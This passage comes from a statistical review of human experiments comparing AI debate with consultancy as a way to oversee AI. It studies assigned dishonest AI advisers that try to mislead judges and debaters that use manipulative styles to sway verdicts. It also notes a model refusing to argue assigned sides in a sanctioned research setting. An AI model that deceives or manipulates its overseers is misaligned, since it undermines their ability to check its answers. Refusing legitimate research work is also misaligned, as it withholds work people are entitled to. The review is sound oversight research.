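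The discrepancy comes from the standard errors, which are 0.060 in the model and about 0.094 in the *t*-test. The model has random intercepts for participants, topics and questions but no random slope for the change over time, so it assumes that everyone in a group moved by the same amount, apart from noise in single answers.

The published figures show that this is wrong. Based on the model's standard error, noise in single answers would give participants' average changes a standard deviation of about 0.30, but the observed standard deviation was about 0.49. The rest, √(0.49² − 0.30²) ≈ 0.39, is real variation in how far people moved, which the *t*-test includes and the model leaves out. The model also dropped nine people who had not answered the background questions, but a version with all 106 gave the same pattern of results, so the exclusions are not the cause.

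The *t*-test is the more credible test for a claim about other participants. Recchia and colleagues had preregistered it as their main test and reported it that way. Without the preregistration, a researcher could have led with p = 0.010 and a finding that guidance does harm.

The model's other estimates are useful for planning. The standard deviation of the intercepts was 0.29 between participants and 0.85 between questions, so questions differed about three times as much as people did. Some of the variation between questions reflects whether GPT-4 had given the right answer. But these figures measure variation in overall skill and difficulty, and planners also need to know how much the gap itself varies, which the model did not estimate.

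### An earlier test of one-turn debate

A preliminary experiment by the same team resembled debate more closely. The team recruited 192 people online, and each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, whose answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each side. Those participants were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, and the benefit was not significant in the registered test.

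The registered models included random effects for participants and questions, but some were singular and others failed to converge. The researchers therefore also reported simpler models that omit those effects and so don't account for the clustering. Their appendix lists this and other departures from the plan. For example, they had intended to recruit people who had taken an earlier reasoning test, but opened the study to others after a 20-person pilot because so few test-takers took part.

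The most encouraging result for debate came from an unregistered analysis. On the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). A test of a related registered hypothesis, that the arguments would make people better at following the AI only when it was right, had found no significant effect (p = 0.48). The exploratory result could well be real, since debate is meant to expose errors, but the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. The next step would be to register that comparison and run it on new questions.

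### A registered study of debate itself

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, registered an experiment in which each participant read one AI debate about a detective story and picked the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or logical fallacies. The style moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The experiment did not include consultancy, so it did not measure the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy.

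The researchers' published list of departures from their plan shows how much a registration can leave open. They had planned to exclude anyone who failed a comprehension or attention check but had not defined either check. They excluded 31 of 400 people, nearly all for reading faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that was not in the plan. They also replaced two recruitment stages with four, to catch problems with data quality, and dropped a hypothesis about differences between human and AI judges. None of these changes looks suspicious, and readers can judge each one because the original plan is public.

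The main analysis ignores clustering by treating the 369 verdicts as independent, although they concern only 68 debates about four stories. The result would probably remain significant after accounting for clustering by debate. Each manipulated debate had between four and five readers, so the intraclass correlation within a debate would have to be about 0.4 to raise the p-value above 0.05. Clustering by story is harder to rule out as a problem, because four stories are too few to show whether the effect differs between them.

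One finding from the same study was not preregistered, and the evidence for it is much weaker than its p-value suggests. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second (p < 0.001). But the researchers kept the speaking order fixed within each story, so the result compares one pair of stories with another, and one pair may have been easier.

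Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used preregistration at a much larger scale in neighboring research on persuasion. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people.

### The code-debate pilots

Researchers rarely publish unsuccessful pilots, but a team at New York University described theirs in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. They wanted a wider gap in expertise than they could get by hiding a short story from the judges, so they asked people who could not program to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The experts were language models, and the judges could search the web.

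The same five judges took part in both pilots, and all of them had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. In each pilot, every judge judged two debates and two consultancies, and all five worked on the same four questions.

| Pilot | Questions | Expert | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Easier code | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Harder code | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

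The team dropped the project because the models argued badly for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo was vague, and one debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. It refused less often on the harder questions, but there the debaters with the correct answer also made too many mistakes.

The post's author does not consider this a negative result for debate. The experiment was meant to imitate an AI system that can deceive a less expert judge, and judges who are right in 19 of 20 consultancies are not being deceived. The sample was also too small for the difference to count against debate. Judges were right in 16 of 20 debates, and a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time even if all the verdicts were independent. The verdicts were not independent, since both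 errors in the first pilot's debates concerned the same question.

The argument about validity is reasonable, but it is risky if researchers apply it only after seeing the results. Debate looks best when consultancy does badly, so if teams abandon every setting in which consultancy does well, the published studies will come from the settings that favor debate. A pilot this small can also mislead, because consultancy with a true accuracy of 75 percent would produce at least nine correct verdicts out of ten about 24 percent of the time.

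A team can reduce the risk by stating beforehand how often a dishonest consultant must succeed for the setting to count as a fair test, and by leaving the pilot verdicts out of the main analysis. Publishing the abandoned pilots, as this group did, lets readers see how many settings the researchers tried.

Pilots are best used to check whether the procedure works. With ten verdicts per protocol, the standard error of the gap is about 18 points, so a pilot gap is too imprecise to guide the choice of sample size. In the code pilots, 40 verdicts were enough to expose a problem that would have spoiled a full study.

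### Leaving room to explore

Many researchers would object that preregistration suits mature questions and that debate is not one, because its protocols are still changing. Michael and colleagues developed consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the code-debate team replaced both its questions and its model after 20 sessions. A plan registered at the start would have tied either group to a design it soon had good reason to abandon.

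This is a good argument against registering the design phase, but a weaker one against registering the final comparison, which can use separate questions. Khan and colleagues kept new questions for their final test, so they could have registered a plan just before it without giving up any freedom in the design phase. Readers could also have learned from the plan which test produced the p-value of 0.048 and whether the researchers had chosen it in advance.

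In a registered report, reviewers assess the study plan before the researchers have results. PCI Registered Reports, which organizes such reviews, has separate rules for pilot studies, for registering a project in increments and for including unregistered analyses in the final report.

The main drawback of reserving questions for the final test is that researchers can't use them to improve the protocol. Khan and colleagues used about three-quarters of their questions before the final test. It would often be better to use about a quarter beforehand and keep the rest for the test. Researchers can reuse a small set of exploratory questions with new pilot judges, because fitting the protocol too closely to those questions does no lasting harm. The final test needs many questions that nobody has used for tuning. Ideally it would also have new judges, because a protocol can become fitted to the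 habits of the 20 people who helped develop it.

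## How far the published results could be noise

Preregistration keeps false positives near their stated rate, but it does not make a small study's estimate accurate. If the true accuracy gap is small, a small study will find a significant result only when its sample happens to overstate the gap. Most of the human evidence for debate consists of gaps of about 10 percentage points, and some of the studies that found them had at most a 50% chance of detecting a gap that size.

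### Errors of sign and size

Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described in 2014 how a statistically significant estimate can mislead. It can have the wrong sign, so that consultancy appears better when debate is, or it can have the right sign and be much too large. They measured errors of size with the exaggeration ratio, which is how many times larger than the true effect a significant estimate is on average:

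$$\text{exaggeration ratio} = \frac{\text{average size of the significant estimates}}{\text{size of the true effect}}.$$

To calculate how much significant results exaggerate a gap, a researcher assumes a true gap, imagines repeating the study many times, and averages only the significant results. For the 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the standard error of the gap is about 5.4 points if the verdicts are independent. An estimate therefore has to exceed about 10 points to be significant.

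| True gap | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 80% | 16.9 points | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 10 points | 46% | 14.6 points | 1.5 | Almost none |
| 5 points | 15% | 13.3 points | 2.7 | 1% |
| 3 points | 9% | 12.9 points | 4.3 | 7% |

If the true gap is 5 points, every statistically significant estimate in debate's favor is at least twice the true gap. Clustering with a design effect of 1.5 raises the exaggeration ratio to 1.7 for a true gap of 10 points and 3.2 for a true gap of 5.

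These ratios are averages over all the significant results the study could have produced. The observed gap of about 10 points only just reached significance, so it is smaller than the average significant result in every row. If the true gap is 5 points, the observed gap is twice as large, and if the true gap is 10 points, it is about right. The study alone cannot show which is true, because its estimate of the gap is uncertain. A wrong sign is a minor concern unless the true gap is very small.

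### One verdict, two judges

Michael and colleagues report percentages, not counts, but 130 correct verdicts out of 154 and 71 out of 96 match those percentages and reproduce the published p-value of 0.04. We can use these counts to calculate how much the p-value would change if one verdict were different.

| Change | Debate | Consultancy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 0.043 |
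| One debate verdict wrong instead of right | 129 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 0.059 |
| One consultancy verdict right instead of wrong | 130 of 154 | 72 of 96 | 0.066 |
| One debate verdict right instead of wrong | 131 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 0.030 |
| One extra debate, judged wrongly | 130 of 155 | 71 of 96 | 0.056 |

The case in the last row is a real possibility, because the study's main results count 154 human debates and its robustness checks count 155. The choice of test also matters as much as any single verdict. A common version of the same test, with a continuity correction for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.063 for the original counts.

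None of this changes the estimated gap by more than about a point. The evidence for debate is modest and nearly the same at p = 0.06 as at p = 0.04, so the table is a reason not to treat a "significant" result as conclusive.

Individual judges matter more. Two of them were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and one of the study's authors later wrote that these perfect records were their own and Michael's. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80 percent. Using only those debates reduces the gap over the 74 percent for all consultancies to about 6 points (95 percent interval −6 to 17, p = 0.32).

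That comparison is unfair to debate, because it removes two strong judges from one protocol and leaves them in the other. A fair comparison would also drop their consultancies, but the study does not report those separately. Suppose the two judged the same share of the consultancies as of the debates, about 22 of the 96. If they were right in 20 of the 22, the other judges scored 69 percent in consultancy, and debate's lead is nearly 11 points. If they were right in only 16, the others scored 74 percent, and the lead is about 5 points. Michael has said the pair did comparatively worse outside human debate, which makes the smaller lead more plausible than it would otherwise be.

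Dropping judges because they had perfect records is also a biased test, since it is bound to lower the accuracy in debate. A better test would drop all six members of the research team who took part, because they knew what the study was testing, whatever their scores. Anyone with the verdicts labeled by judge could do this in a few minutes.

### The objections in 2023

A commenter on habryka (2023), *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* pointed out that the study had four conditions and that only one comparison of accuracy between debate and consultancy was significant, at p = 0.04. The commenter thought the error bars looked too wide for the sample sizes, doubted that anyone had corrected for multiple tests, and suspected that an academic group would have called almost any result promising.

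Michael answered that the team did see the result as positive. Their primary comparison was the one with human experts, where they had expected a clear difference from the start, and they had not corrected for multiple tests. Michael also wished they had more data, but each human debate took about two person-hours, and training and supervising the participants took much more.

If the comparison was primary from the start, its p-value needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but without a dated public plan readers have to take that on trust. The complaint that the error bars overlap is weaker. They are 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly 79 to 90 percent for debate and 65 to 83 percent for consultancy. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the two estimates is significant, because the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard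 errors.

The author who had judged with Michael gave a different defense, arguing that careless judging caused many of the errors in debate and that more careful judges could reach 90 percent accuracy or higher, whereas errors in consultancy seemed harder to fix. The study's error analysis partly supports this. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing sides, while in 52 percent of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. But the researchers assigned these causes after the fact, knowing which protocol each error came from, and had only about 25 errors per protocol.

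Another commenter rejected the charge of spin, because some of the same researchers had already published two studies in which debate did not help.

### Two studies that found no benefit

Both earlier studies used QuALITY, the source of the questions that Michael and colleagues used later. For the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. The workers had only the full, searchable story in one condition, the story and both sides' quotations in another, and the story, quotations and arguments in a third. Each worker rotated through the conditions but never saw the same question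 twice.

The researchers had chosen each wrong answer because it had misled readers under a time limit, because readers with unlimited time had called it the best distractor, or for both reasons. They report accuracy separately for these groups of questions:

| Why the wrong answer was chosen | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
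| Misled readers under a time limit | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Best distractor for readers without a limit | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations helped, and adding arguments to them lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points overall. The researchers give no confidence interval, but in their public dataset three workers answered each of 1,472 questions in each condition, which makes about 4,400 verdicts per condition. If judges and questions vary as much as assumed earlier for the study by Khan and colleagues, the 95 percent interval for the effect of the arguments runs from about −5 to 0 points. A lack of power therefore does not explain this null result. One-turn arguments gave readers with 90 seconds and a searchable story no useful help beyond the quotations.

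Later that year Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counterarguments. They chose the better half of 32 pilot judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. Judges who saw the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. Leaving out abstentions, accuracy was 78 percent with the arguments and 81 percent without them. When the researchers changed the bonuses to reward abstaining, accuracy was 83 percent with or without the arguments.

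An analysis of variance found no significant effect of the arguments, but the sample was small. The degrees of freedom in one of the published tests imply that it included only 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the confidence interval around the 3-point loss would run from about −9 to 3, even with unlimited verdicts from each judge. The study makes a large benefit unlikely in this setting but doesn't rule out a small one.

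In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) described the one-turn result as a very slight reason to think that debate would be hard to use in practice. Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, replied that debates with more turns could probably handle these questions, and that it would be a significant finding if they could not. He wrote this more than a year before Michael and colleagues reported their positive result, so the idea that longer debates would work better was not invented to explain that result.

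The 2022 and 2023 results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a reader who already has the story and the best quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether a judge who cannot see the story does better with two opposing experts than with one, a condition called consultancy. Neither 2022 study had a condition like consultancy. Even the 2022 comparison with no help is less negative than the titles suggest. Workers with quotations and arguments beat those with only the story by about 3 points, and the quotations are part of what a debate provides.

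Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates worked better. The debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked another rebuttal. The judge could ask questions. The judge also depended on the debaters, whereas a reader with the story might have learned more by skimming it than from the debaters.

A simpler explanation is that debate helps by showing the judge quotations from both sides, and that the arguments add little. Judges in human consultancy saw more of the story than judges in human debate (5.8 percent against 3.5 percent) and still did worse, so the amount of quotation cannot explain the gap, though the balance between the sides might. Showing quotations from both experts, without arguments, to judges who cannot see the story would test this.

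### The argument that debate beats consultancy

The claim that debate helps judges more than consultancy does depends on four premises.

1. Judges in the experiments were right more often in debate.
2. The gap is larger than chance would produce, after allowing for clustering.
3. The protocol caused the gap, and not the choice of judges or questions or the order of the sessions.
4. The published comparisons are a fair sample of the ones that researchers have run.

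Judges were more accurate in debate in four comparisons, by 9 to 10.5 points. The exception among the full studies is the GPT-4 half of the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where judges were about 2 points less accurate in debate. The calculation below includes that result, because dropping it after seeing the data on the grounds that GPT-4 argued badly would be the kind of choice that produces false findings.

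Whether chance could explain the gaps is a question for all five comparisons together. The standard method weights each gap *g*ᵢ by the inverse of its squared standard error, so that precise studies count for more:

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}, \qquad SE(\hat g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}.$$

The naive standard errors in the table assume that all verdicts are independent. The inflated ones assume that the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across judges and 20 points across questions. Carro and colleagues' participants each gave only one verdict, so the inflated error in that row instead uses a design effect of 1.3 to account for shared topics.

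| Comparison | Gap in points | Naive standard error | Weight | Inflated standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 10.5 | 5.3 | 10% | 6.1 | 15% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | −2.1 | 6.4 | 7% | 7.1 | 11% |
| Khan and colleagues, both versions | 10.0 | 2.4 | 49% | 4.4 | 30% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10.1 | 3.2 | 29% | 3.9 | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues | 8.9 | 7.6 | 5% | 8.7 | 8% |
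| **Pooled** | **9.2 naive, 8.7 inflated** | **1.7** | | **2.4** | |

With naive standard errors, the 95 percent interval for the pooled gap runs from about 6 to 12 points. With inflated standard errors, it runs from 4 to 13. If the gap varied twice as much between judges and questions as assumed, the estimate would be about 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 15. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the results as a whole, although it could explain any of the smaller ones. The overall result also doesn't depend on any single study. If the study by Khan and colleagues or the one by Rahman and colleagues is left out, the pooled gap is still about 8 points and the interval excludes zero. If both are left out, the gap falls to 6 points and the interval includes zero.

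The four positive gaps lie within 2 points of one another. Independent estimates with standard errors this large would rarely be this close, so the closeness is probably a coincidence and should not make anyone more confident that the true gap is 10 points.

It is less certain that the protocol caused the gap, because only Khan and colleagues rotated the same judges and questions through both protocols. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the session order and judge selection probably favored debate. If these advantages accounted for 5 of the 10 points, the pooled gap falls from 8.7 to about 7, with an interval from 2 to 11. The faults in the other designs don't clearly favor either protocol. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy months after debate, which could have helped either one. Carro and colleagues ran the protocols as separate experiments, and their debate group happened to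 start 10 points behind.

### Unpublished results, shared questions and shared teams

Pooling makes matters worse if researchers publish mainly the results that favor debate. Christiano said in the 2022 discussion that people do not normally publish early-stage and negative results. For example, in the same discussion Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments with Christiano, posted transcripts of debates about a short story and said that the team did not expect debate to work robustly on such questions. Human debaters often could not say which words had convinced them that a passage had a hidden meaning. Those debates have no accuracy figure to pool.

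With inflated errors, it would take about 17 hidden studies with a gap of exactly zero, each as precise as the human half of the study by Michael and colleagues, for the interval around the pooled gap to reach zero. That many is hard to believe, since each debate takes two person-hours. But if each hidden study favored consultancy by 5 points, four would be enough. Small pilots are also easier to abandon than full studies. Including the code-debate pilots at New York University alone, where judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, would lower the pooled gap from 8.7 to 7.9 points.

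Another check makes the worst-case assumption that the significant results would not have been published if they had missed the 0.05 threshold. The best-fitting true gap for the human half of Michael and colleagues' study is then only about 3 points, because a result that barely passes such a filter is weak evidence of a large effect. Khan and colleagues' combined result and Rahman and colleagues' result are well past the threshold, so their estimates hardly change. The pooled gap with naive errors drops from 9.2 to about 8 points.

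Such a strict filter is unlikely here. Bowman's group published two null results and stated them in the titles, and Michael and colleagues reported the GPT-4 conditions in the same paper as the favorable ones. Selective publication has probably inflated the pooled gap by a point or two, but only an unusual amount of it could have created the whole gap.

Shared questions are a bigger limitation. Three of the five comparisons use science fiction stories from QuALITY, so if debate suits that kind of question unusually well, all three estimates are too high. The pooled standard error does not account for this. If the true gap varies between kinds of question with a standard deviation of 5 points, and we treat stories, COVID-19 claims and science topics as three kinds, the estimate for questions in general is still about 9 points, but the interval widens to between 1 and 17. The 5 points is a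 guess, because three kinds are far too few to estimate the standard deviation.

The research teams also overlap. Bowman worked on the null studies and on Michael and colleagues' study, and Michael and colleagues thank Khan and Hughes for comments on their draft. Carro and colleagues share no author with these studies, but their result has the smallest weight in the pool with either set of errors. Overlap does not bias a result by itself, but it can lead several teams to adopt the same design choice. Every comparison in the pool uses the form of consultancy that Michael and colleagues devised, in which the consultant is assigned a side. More studies of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not test whether that choice affects the results.

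The later human experiments, by Rahman and colleagues in 2025 and Carro and colleagues in 2026, both used AI experts, new subjects and judges who held opinions beforehand, so neither is a direct replication. Compared with a direct replication, their agreement with the earlier gap is stronger evidence about other settings and weaker evidence about whether the 2023 result would recur with the same stories and protocol.

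### Claims with weaker support

The pooled gap applies only to debate compared with an adviser who must argue for an assigned side. Three broader claims that often accompany it each have less evidence.

Judges do better with debate than with no help when they have no other information. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 60 percent with only the question and answers, a difference far too large to be noise. But almost any honest quotation from a hidden story would help such a judge. When readers could consult the story themselves, the arguments did not improve their accuracy. Elasky and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that some of debate's benefit comes from finding evidence rather than checking claims. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges, found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly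 when the debaters had no hidden text. Human judges improved on their own first answers in the studies on COVID-19 and science, but neither study had a group that simply thought for longer and answered again.

The evidence that debate beats an adviser who is free to choose a side comes from language-model judges. Elasky and Nakasako paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as its judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B, and found no meaningful improvement over consultancy for either pair. In later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped in three of five pairings, and only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. The researchers call this condition a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings. With human judges, letting the adviser choose a side could remove most of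 a 10-point gap, as the sample-size calculation showed.

Another baseline would give the judge two advisers, one for each side, who never respond to each other. Comparing debate with this "double consultancy" would show whether judges gain from the two sides responding to each other or only from hearing both. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest baseline in one set of experiments with trained debating models. The one-turn arguments that Parrish and colleagues collected have almost this form, but their readers could also search the story.

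Beyond reading comprehension, the COVID-19 and science studies together give a gap of about 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 17 after inflating the errors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, where debate had the advantages of coming second and having selected judges. Taking 5 points off their gap for those advantages lowers the combined gap to 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 13, and the evidence then no longer looks as strong as the evidence from stories. Carro and colleagues avoided both problems, but no domain expert checked the statements they used as right and wrong answers, and their estimate of the gap is too uncertain to settle the question.
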